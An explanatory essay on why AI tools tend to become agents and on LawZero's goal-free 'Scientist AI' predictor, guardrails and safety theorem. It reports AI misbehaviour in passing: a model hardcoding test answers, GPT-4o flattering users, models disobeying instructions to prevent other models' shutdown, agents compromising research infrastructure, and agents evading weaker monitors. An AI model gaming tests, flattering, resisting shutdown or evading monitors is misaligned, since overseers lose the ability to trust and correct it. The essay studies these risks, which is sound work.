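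Most language models also go through further training, in which developers reward whole answers. Whether this creates the incentive depends on what they reward. If they ask a model about past events that it hasn't seen and score it on the known results, its answers can't affect those results. If they publish its forecasts and reward it according to how events then turn out, all the conditions hold. Some much simpler systems already come close. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles, because they feed people stories that reinforce their existing views. An aggregator that learns from clicks is scored after readers see its selection, which has helped to form their tastes.

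## Why tools get turned into agents

The remedies for oracles depend on the system only answering questions, but its owners may have good reasons to let it do more. A tool AI is safer than an agent mainly because people take the actions, and it loses that advantage once they let it act for them. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether people would let tools act, and events since 2023 have tested their forecasts.

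### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky made the case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that was working towards a safe superhuman agent. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that a very capable AI would be an agent. His model for a tool was Google Maps, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver into taking its route.

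A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed a far more capable "Google Maps AGI", which Karnofsky wrote out as a short program. The program uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of each possible action and scores that outcome against the user's goal. Its last line reports the best action, and changing "report" to "execute" turns the tool into an agent.

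Karnofsky believed that programmers can separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, so they can make the safer choice of having a program report its result instead of acting on it. He thought people should expect future AI to work this way by default.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a very capable AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that a planner has to collect data, which is a kind of acting. Karnofsky would let it collect data by a few safe methods and otherwise only recommend what to collect. People could then drop their checks one by one where the system had proved reliable. But a tool whose users keep dropping checks becomes an agent, which weakens this answer.

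He also considered the worry that people would build agents in a race for power. He thought that anyone so reckless would ignore research on safe goals anyway, and that security measures were the way to stop them.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, doubted that the tool would stay a tool, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries it out. He also expected competing groups to feel strong pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky conceded that the master program was probably easy to add. But he wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

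### The work hidden in "show me the plan"

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most of the difficulty is in the parts that tools and agents share. Both need a model of the world, a way of working out what the user wants, and a method for finding good plans, and changing the program's last line changes none of these.

Searching for plans is harder than it looks in Karnofsky's program, because no computer can go through every possible action. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A system that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would also pick a good plan instead of the best one, and its choice would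 depend on details of its search that the user never sees.

The tool also has to explain its plan. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions, so it has to leave nearly everything out. If its designers program it to choose the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs, it will be choosing its words for their effect on a person.

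Yudkowsky adapted an example of how this could go wrong from one of his readers. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the designers score the system on good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, it may tell people falsehoods that lead them to those outcomes. This is similar to the problem with the forecaster that earns its best score by causing a bank run.

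This objection doesn't apply to Google Maps, which draws its route line by a fixed rule, without comparing how drivers would react to different drawings. It applies better to chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users because the company had given too much weight to their thumbs-up ratings.

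Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions rather than acting. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice programs that put something on a screen, so they overlook these.

### Plans that include the planner

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. A good plan makes the best use of its owner's resources, and the AI itself is one of them. For many goals, then, the best plan a very capable tool could find is to let the tool pursue the goal directly.

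This need not be explicit in the plan. Carrying out the plan could copy the tool's software into an agent, or lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that their approval becomes a formality.

One reader objected that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. If people tell a tool to suggest a plan and then stop, it will stop, but the plan it suggests can still be one that turns it into an agent.

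The argument does require a planner that can count itself among the available resources. Google Maps can't, because its plans consist only of roads, but a chatbot can. If a shop owner asks a chatbot how to answer customers' emails overnight, it may well advise her to have an AI system send the replies. That could be good advice, and she could follow it without anyone having deceived her.

### What human review costs

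In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons. The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to approve or carry out what it proposes, and as the machine gets faster, the waiting takes up a growing share of the total time.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. Suppose that human review takes a fraction h of the time a job needs, and that the machine's part becomes s times faster. The whole job then becomes

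1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. However large s gets, this can never exceed 1/h.

| Share of time that review takes at first | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

Gwern's example is high-speed share trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can never more than double the firm's trading speed, and competitors without that person will beat it. He therefore finds the Knight Capital disaster unsurprising, since no firm in that business can stay profitable with many people slowing down its software.

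The incentive to remove the reviewer also grows as the machine gets faster. If a job needs nine hours of machine time and one hour of review, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once the machine is 100 times faster, its part takes just over five minutes and the review still takes an hour, so dropping the review makes the job about 12 times faster. An owner who sensibly kept the reviewer in the first case may drop them in the second, even though the reviewer catches just as many mistakes.

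Human review still limits output when many machines run at once. A person who spends an hour reviewing each job can approve only eight in an eight-hour day, whether eight machines are working or eight thousand. To get more done, the owner has to hire more reviewers, check only some of the jobs, or check each one less carefully.

People may also become the weaker part of a human-machine team. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose among moves that their programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

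Speed matters much less in some other kinds of work. A hospital that takes an extra hour to check a treatment plan won't usually lose its patients to a faster hospital. Gwern accepts that regulation, and the fear of rare disasters or of many copies failing together, may slow the adoption of agents or even stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Whether agents also learn better

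Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can do what a tool does by only answering, so it should never do worse, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. It can also choose which examples to study, how long to think about a question, and when to look something up.

Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an engineer knows that a glue fails somewhere below 1,000 degrees and wants to find that temperature to the nearest degree. She may need a thousand tests or more if somebody else picks the temperatures at random, but ten are enough if she picks each one herself, halfway between the highest temperature at which the glue held and the lowest at which it failed. Each test then halves the remaining range, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

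The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that had never come up in a human game.

Both examples show that a good learner needs to make choices, but the choices are narrow. A program that picks the next test temperature has a slight goal, in LawZero's sense, and can affect only the glue. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates a system from its surroundings, and that a system can do more when it can model and control more of them. This is true of learning to run a factory, but much less obviously so of learning to answer questions about one.

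### Drexler's services and Barak's forklift

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most developed case against expecting AI to take the form of agents in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He pictured many systems that would each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including speeding up AI research, without any single system having both broad abilities and lasting goals of its own. Drexler knew that companies could also build agents but, as Gwern notes, he expected specialised tools to outcompete them economically.

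The computer scientist Boaz Barak has answered Gwern more directly, arguing that training a model to predict a fixed body of text is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, the model on which OpenAI first based ChatGPT, went into such a predictor, which he compared to a forklift. A light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a person in every decision.

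Barak's picture is encouraging for people who want a capable system without goals, and LawZero hopes to build even its agents on top of a predictor. But if the layer that turns a predictor into an agent is thin, anyone who has the predictor could build an agent with little extra work, which is what Tallinn feared.

### What companies built

Tallinn's master program appeared in the spring of 2023, when a programmer published Auto-GPT within weeks of GPT-4's release. This free software prompted the model for a plan, carried out the next step, fed back the result and prompted it again. The loop was as simple as Tallinn had expected, but it was not much use because the model often strayed from its task or repeated the same steps.

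Developers therefore changed the models as well as the software around them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first convincing results came in mid-2023, when his team found it could train models to reason at length. OpenAI says this training taught its o-series models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Three years later, according to Pachocki, such models operate computers and carry out research projects.

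Companies soon began to sell these agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects announcements from 2025. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and xAI each proclaimed an age of agents, and Google showed software that learns a task after a user demonstrates it once.

The supplement also argues that training a model to be effective makes it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intend. Its best evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. Anthropic had not asked for this, but the training rewarded code that passed the tests, even when it cheated. This is goal-directedness in LawZero's sense, though cheating on a single task is weak evidence of any aim that lasts beyond it.

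AI research offers some of the most detailed figures on how much work agents now do alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports estimates OpenAI published in November for tasks its researchers had handed to agents.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

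For the shorter tasks, success means the agent finished without anyone stepping in. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The results were also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of the complex programming tasks involved in running finished models.

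Amdahl's law limits how much agents could speed up the shorter tasks. Suppose each task takes a person the same amount of time, agents work instantly, and people redo every task an agent fails. If agents succeed at 23 per cent of the tasks, the work can go at most 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as fast. At 46 per cent, the limit is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The actual gain would be smaller because people would also have to check the successes.

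That checking takes a lot of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that review has also become the next bottleneck in ordinary programming, now that agents write code so quickly.

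People also still direct much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that, over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

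### Which forecasts held

Karnofsky was right that a system can calculate what to do without doing it. The same language model can draft an email for someone to read or, with different software around it, send the email. He was wrong about what people would find tempting, since the largest AI companies now sell systems that connect calculating to acting, which he thought no reasonable person would want. He also expected people to write the crucial algorithms themselves, as he believed they had done for chess. Developers trained neural networks instead, and they can't read a network's reasoning the way he hoped to read a tool's.

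Yudkowsky's claim about shared parts has held up well, because developers make chatbots and agents from the same models. GPT-4o's flattery of users mildly supports his worry about explanations, though it falls far short of his example of the patient. Armstrong's argument has hardly been tested, because people connected models to their email and code simply to get work done, without needing a clever plan to persuade them.

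Drexler's forecast did badly in office work and programming, where he expected many specialised services to share jobs that a few general models now do. It did better in biology, where protein-design models are still narrow and general agents have begun to operate them. He was also right that AI could speed up AI research one task at a time, without a single program that rewrites itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. According to The Rundown AI, the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor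 in his company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Gwern and Barak were each partly right about learning. As Gwern expected, practice at reasoning and at long tasks gave models abilities that prediction alone had not. But the practice started from a model that had already learned from a fixed body of text, and Pachocki describes the practice as "unlocking" what that model could do, which is close to Barak's view. Barak's figure of 99.9 per cent comes from a model that predates this kind of training, so it is weak evidence of how thin the added layer is today.

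Gwern's economic forecast proved the most accurate. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical. The pressure to use agents also persisted after OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for about two weeks, and in August it imposed further restrictions on its most capable model, Astra. Over the following week, researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop in computing power going to Astra.

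But companies have not yet removed people from decisions as fully as Gwern's trading example suggests. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude acted as an agent until the last step, when it left the decision to a person, as Karnofsky wanted a tool to do. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to release a model, and in August high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote.

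## Designing a capable predictor that has no goals

The strong pressure to build agents does not prove that a highly capable AI system has to be one. LawZero is trying to build a predictor, called the Scientist AI, that knows as much as the best AI systems but has no goals. LawZero's scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Earlier oracle researchers mostly started with a powerful system that might have goals, then tried to contain it or choose its rewards carefully. LawZero wants to train the system so that goals never form. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the result to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people respond to it stupidly.

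### Where unintended goals come from

Bengio and colleagues use "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. They attribute it to both stages of a language model's training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate text by people, who often write to persuade or to protect themselves, so it may learn to pursue those aims too. In the second, developers reward the answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this trains the model to "care" about the consequences of what it writes.

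Bengio told 80,000 Hours about tests in which models disobeyed instructions to stop people from shutting down other models. He suspects the models were imitating humans, because humans tend to protect their own kind and it is hard to see what reward the models would gain. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the behaviour alone which stage of training produced it.

LawZero's programme began with the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposed a system with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to check what their AI agents were about to do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, turns the idea into a list of mathematical requirements and tries to prove that a system that meets them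 is unlikely to be dangerous.

### One sentence through the system

The first of the July design's three stages is software that relabels text. One of the paper's examples is a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model trains on the sentence as it stands. The Scientist AI would instead train on a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

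Bengio and colleagues call this relabelling epistemic contextualisation, and they call a record of what somebody said a communication act. Most text becomes communication acts, including scientists' statements of their theories. Even "Red is the best color" can be recorded as something a particular person said. Measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs that somebody has run are instead written directly as facts, in a visibly different format. They form a much smaller set.

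In the second stage, developers train a neural network, the predictor, to estimate how probable statements are. The design requires that the possible explanations for the society's claim include the claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upward. A component called the explainer generates others, for instance that the claim came from a group with a shared false belief. The predictor gives each explanation a probability.

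Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of a starting estimate after updating it on the evidence. For a claim x and a record r, it is

P(x | r) = P(r | x) P(x) / [P(r | x) P(x) + P(r | not x) P(not x)].

If the society would publish its sentence with a probability of 90 per cent whether or not it was true, P(r | x) and P(r | not x) are equal, so the record does not change the probability of x. A thousand copies on similar websites would not change it either. But if a laboratory would report a result 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, its report raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. Measurements also count against the flat-Earth claim. Gravity is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, whereas a flat Earth accelerating upward at a constant rate would give the same reading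 everywhere.

The real target covers an enormous number of statements at once, and its starting estimates give more weight to theories of cause and effect with short descriptions. No computer can calculate it exactly, so the predictor approximates it. The target's answers can be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it "honest" in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the starting estimates, the data and the theories it can express, and not on the effects those answers will have.

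The third stage decides what to release. This is the job of the scaffold, program code that surrounds the predictor. If a pupil asks whether the Earth is accelerating upward, the scaffold gets a probability from the predictor and then asks it a second question, about some harm H that people have specified. This check is the guardrail. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

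where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)) and people choose the threshold α. The flat-Earth answer makes no difference to any likely choice of H, so the pupil gets it. Bengio's example of a question that would fail the check is how to build a bomb.

The scaffold also handles forecasts that change what they predict. The predictor learns to predict what would happen if the system released each possible answer. The scaffold then chooses among the answers that would still be correct after release, using written rules that people can audit. For the newspaper's bank, it could publish the forecast of 10 per cent rather than the one of 90 per cent, so whoever writes the rules still decides the bank's fate. Heitzig points out that the problem of several self-consistent answers therefore arises in the scaffold and not in the predictor.

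### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's main safeguard against goals is consequence-invariant training. Developers must not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause or are expected to cause. This rules out some practices that look harmless, such as keeping the version whose published forecasts came true most often, since that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

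The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on these forecasts. For example, the predictor can learn that a certain answer would cause a panic, but it must never get a better score because the panic happened.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of consequence invariance, based on symmetry. It involves swapping futures that are equally likely under the starting estimates, while leaving the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives matching answers before and after the swap, and a consequence-invariant training process treats the swapped and unswapped predictors alike.

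They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's forecast, if that forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so the predictor can steer the marker and still be accurate. A predictor with the goal of reaching +10 would forecast 75 per cent whenever the marker was to the left of +10, including at +5 and at −5. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75 per cent at +5 has to forecast 25 per cent at −5, and therefore can't push the marker towards +10 from both places.

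But it could push the marker towards 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries there are, which they do not analyse. Human survival and human extinction are not mirror images in any obvious way, so it is unclear how much protection the formal property adds against the outcomes people fear most. The rule against rewarding consequences doesn't need a symmetry, and it probably provides more of the protection.

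### The safety theorem

A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would have no goals, but every real network makes errors, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. The paper's main theorem (5.26) puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold chosen by the designers, compared with a system that never answers.

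To state the theorem, sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the overall share of dangerous predictors is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, and no band's share can exceed C × R. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends almost entirely on how small R and C are.

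The case for a small R is that H should be a harm no single mistake can cause. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many questions, in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 in 100 predictors in a band makes each of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

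0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues stress that the number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the number could be much larger. Suppose that a predictor underrates the harm of emotional dependence on a chatbot. That one fault could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and the share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would conflict with paraphrases and related facts, which would increase the training error. This argument is convincing for a gross misunderstanding, but less so for a subtle one that the data seldom test.

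The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The bands that matter most are those containing the accurate predictors, and they are the hardest to study because a network with random settings is almost never accurate.

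The safety argument also assumes that even the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over a long period. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01, just under the threshold, and the effects add up. The log-odds then rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million risk of harm to about 2 per cent.

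### Dangers that the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers only hidden goals inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse, deliberate tampering with the data, the safety of any agent built around the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

Accidents remain possible because the theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's own estimates, not by what happens in the world. If nobody has recorded that a chemical is poisonous, the predictor may rate it as safe, and by this standard it has made no error. A predictor in a missile-warning centre could likewise honestly report an attack that wasn't happening if its sensor data were false and nothing in its records made a fault seem likely. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor, which would help with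 such mistakes.

People could still misuse the predictor, and greater accuracy would make misuse more dangerous. Someone with unrestricted access could ask it which of a thousand molecules was most likely to kill. The guardrail would block the question, but it is code around the network, and whoever controls the system can remove it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that governments and developers will have to restrict access. They suggest a public version that takes questions only in the factual format and does not predict how agents would behave, so that users cannot ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD.

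Bengio thinks a small group using AI to seize power is now probably a greater danger than AI escaping human control, because he believes he has found a way to prevent such an escape. He warns that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether a goal could form anyway

A network may have to plan as people do to predict them well. For example, reliably predicting a chess grandmaster's next move requires some search for good moves. Critics worry that the network could start using this ability to pursue goals of its own.

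Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling somebody's goal is different from having it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder. They argue that a hidden planner would either show up in the system's required explanations or make coordinated errors, which training penalises. But a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), and their paper claims only a partial solution. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. This argument assumes that training has produced the intended predictor, so it can't show that training will do so.

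*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a problem that can arise even if the AI has no hidden goal. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the answer includes building an AI agent to do it. Armstrong made the same argument about tools. In the July design, the predictor only gives probabilities, so the plan would have to come from the explainer or the scaffold, and the guardrail would check it. But the guardrail checks only for harms that people have thought to specify. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They think an imperfect definition will do here, because nothing in the predictor's training rewards finding loopholes, and because doubt about what the definition means should make the guardrail more cautious.

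### Whether anyone can build it

The July paper sets requirements for the relabelling software but gives no finished method. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could choose one format for a whole source instead of judging each statement. For example, a database of computer-checked proofs would get the factual format. He expects a small percentage of errors to do little damage.

A harder problem is that the factual records come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while many of the questions people care about concern psychology or politics, where the data are almost entirely claims. The predictor has to extend the factual format to these subjects. If this fails, Bengio expects hesitant answers, which would be fairly safe. But the predictor might instead learn that in politics "x is true" means roughly "most people say x", and answer confidently. The paper proposes tests for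 this, such as asking the same question in both formats and checking whether the answer stays the same.

The paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by switching off some of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch off some of a model's activity during training, so a model that recognises this might be able to tell when it is being trained. That is a reason to worry about ordinary models, but the study does not test LawZero's alternative.

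Bengio described two tests of LawZero's method. In the first, LawZero wants to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it wants to retrain larger existing models to see whether they become less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second test is already proving difficult. Most of the freely available models LawZero tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their original training had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score would therefore not show that LawZero's method had made a model less capable.

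The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Bengio expects this to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, but a company that wanted a predictor as capable as its agent would have to pay to train both. He said in May that a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero had by then raised about $35 million from philanthropy, he said, and was negotiating with governments for much more. Leading companies could afford a full-scale model, but he thinks they are too busy competing to pay much attention to a different method.

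LawZero therefore plans to start with a cheaper guardrail, made by retraining an existing model. This version would lack the guarantees, but it could still be useful. Some companies now use a model to monitor copies of itself, and a monitor with different training is less likely to share the model's faults. If the monitor is much less capable than the agent it monitors, though, the agent may find ways around it.

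### Turning the predictor into an agent

LawZero is also working on an agent, because customers want them. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing a specified harm, and then choose an action that scores well. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled that people used to criticise the Scientist AI because it would be too easy to turn into an agent.

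Choosing among many actions puts far more strain on a guardrail than checking one. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 1,000. A person who submits a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. If an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If that plan also serves the user's goal better than the safe ones do, the agent will choose it.

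Bengio agrees that no guardrail can withstand an opponent that is free to search for its errors. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network that also estimates how uncertain its answers are, and keeping the agent away from plans for which the guardrail's uncertainty is high. This should work where the network assigns high uncertainty to answers it is likely to get wrong, but it would not catch a harmful plan that the guardrail rates as safe with low uncertainty.

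In May, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the July paper, is more cautious. It describes agents built on the predictor as current research that the safety case does not cover. Such an agent would have affordances, intelligence and the goals its users gave it. Because the system as a whole would have goals, its safety would depend on honest predictions and a sound guardrail.

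## Gradual harm from widespread reliance on tools

Even a perfectly honest predictor would not prevent harm that comes from very many people using safe tools at once. Each use can help the user while the combined effect leaves everybody worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a simple example from road traffic in 1968.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Suppose that 4,000 drivers make the same trip every morning and can go through either A or B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end are narrow, and each takes (number of cars)/100 minutes. The other two roads, from A to the end and from the start to B, always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes

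2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Whatever the rest do, the link is always quicker than either old route. Eventually everyone uses it, and each trip takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes. If all 4,000 drivers avoided the link, each would save 15 minutes, but no driver can save time by avoiding it alone.

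The harm doesn't show at first. If drivers leave the two old routes in equal numbers, the average trip time falls slightly, to 64.7 minutes when 500 people use the link. It returns to 65 minutes at 1,000 users and rises after that. If the city surveyed the first 500 users, they would truthfully report that the link saved them 20 minutes each.

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a safe tool. A similar app would recommend the link to every driver, and each recommendation would be correct.

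The damage in this example is limited. Travel times here rise linearly with traffic, so a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third. The city can also close the new road. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed a major expressway. Anyone who extends this pattern to a whole society has to explain why the harm would be much larger and why nobody could reverse the change.

### Optimising what is easy to measure

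The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave one such account in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is not a reliable way to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has worked. Machine learning makes trial and error far easier, so it improves people's ability to pursue easily measured goals more than their ability to pursue other goals.

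In a hypothetical town with 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600 of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall to 540. If they instead make the report form so tedious that only half the victims finish it, reports fall to 500. A program that tests tactics by counting reports will pick the tedious form, and it needs no concept of deception to do so.

Christiano expects the same to happen with company profits, investors' returns and laws that seem to help voters. For a while, people notice the problem and choose better measures. In the town, for example, they could survey residents instead of counting reports. As the systems become more complex, fixing the measures becomes too hard for people, so they hand the job to more systems trained on some other easy measure. Reformers sense that something is wrong but can't say what to change, partly because most people really are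 getting richer. Countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. Eventually people lose any real influence over where society is going, and they may never agree on when that happened.

Christiano's full account requires a good deal of agency, although the tedious form requires almost none. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, a commentary on the post, rejects the idea that these systems are mere tools. It describes them as "just trying to do their jobs very well", whereas the systems in the second part deliberately take control. In LawZero's terms, the systems in part I have goals and wide affordances. They eventually become so good at manipulation that human reasoning can't compete. With less capable systems, the townspeople would have a good chance of finding out about the form. Christiano thought people would probably avoid this kind of catastrophe.

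### Small harms that weaken a society

The philosopher Toby Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be a "single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, on which harms usually classed as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which these harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they weaken the institutions a society relies on, until a chain of events causes the society to collapse irreversibly.

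In Sienicki and Sienicki's equation, if a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and society has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding all three existential endpoints afterwards, the catastrophe contributes 0.1 per cent to existential risk. If years of distrust and dependence reduced the 99 per cent to 90, the contribution would rise to 1 per cent, even though the catastrophe was no more likely. The argument is weak because nobody has measured how much today's smaller harms reduce a society's ability to recover.

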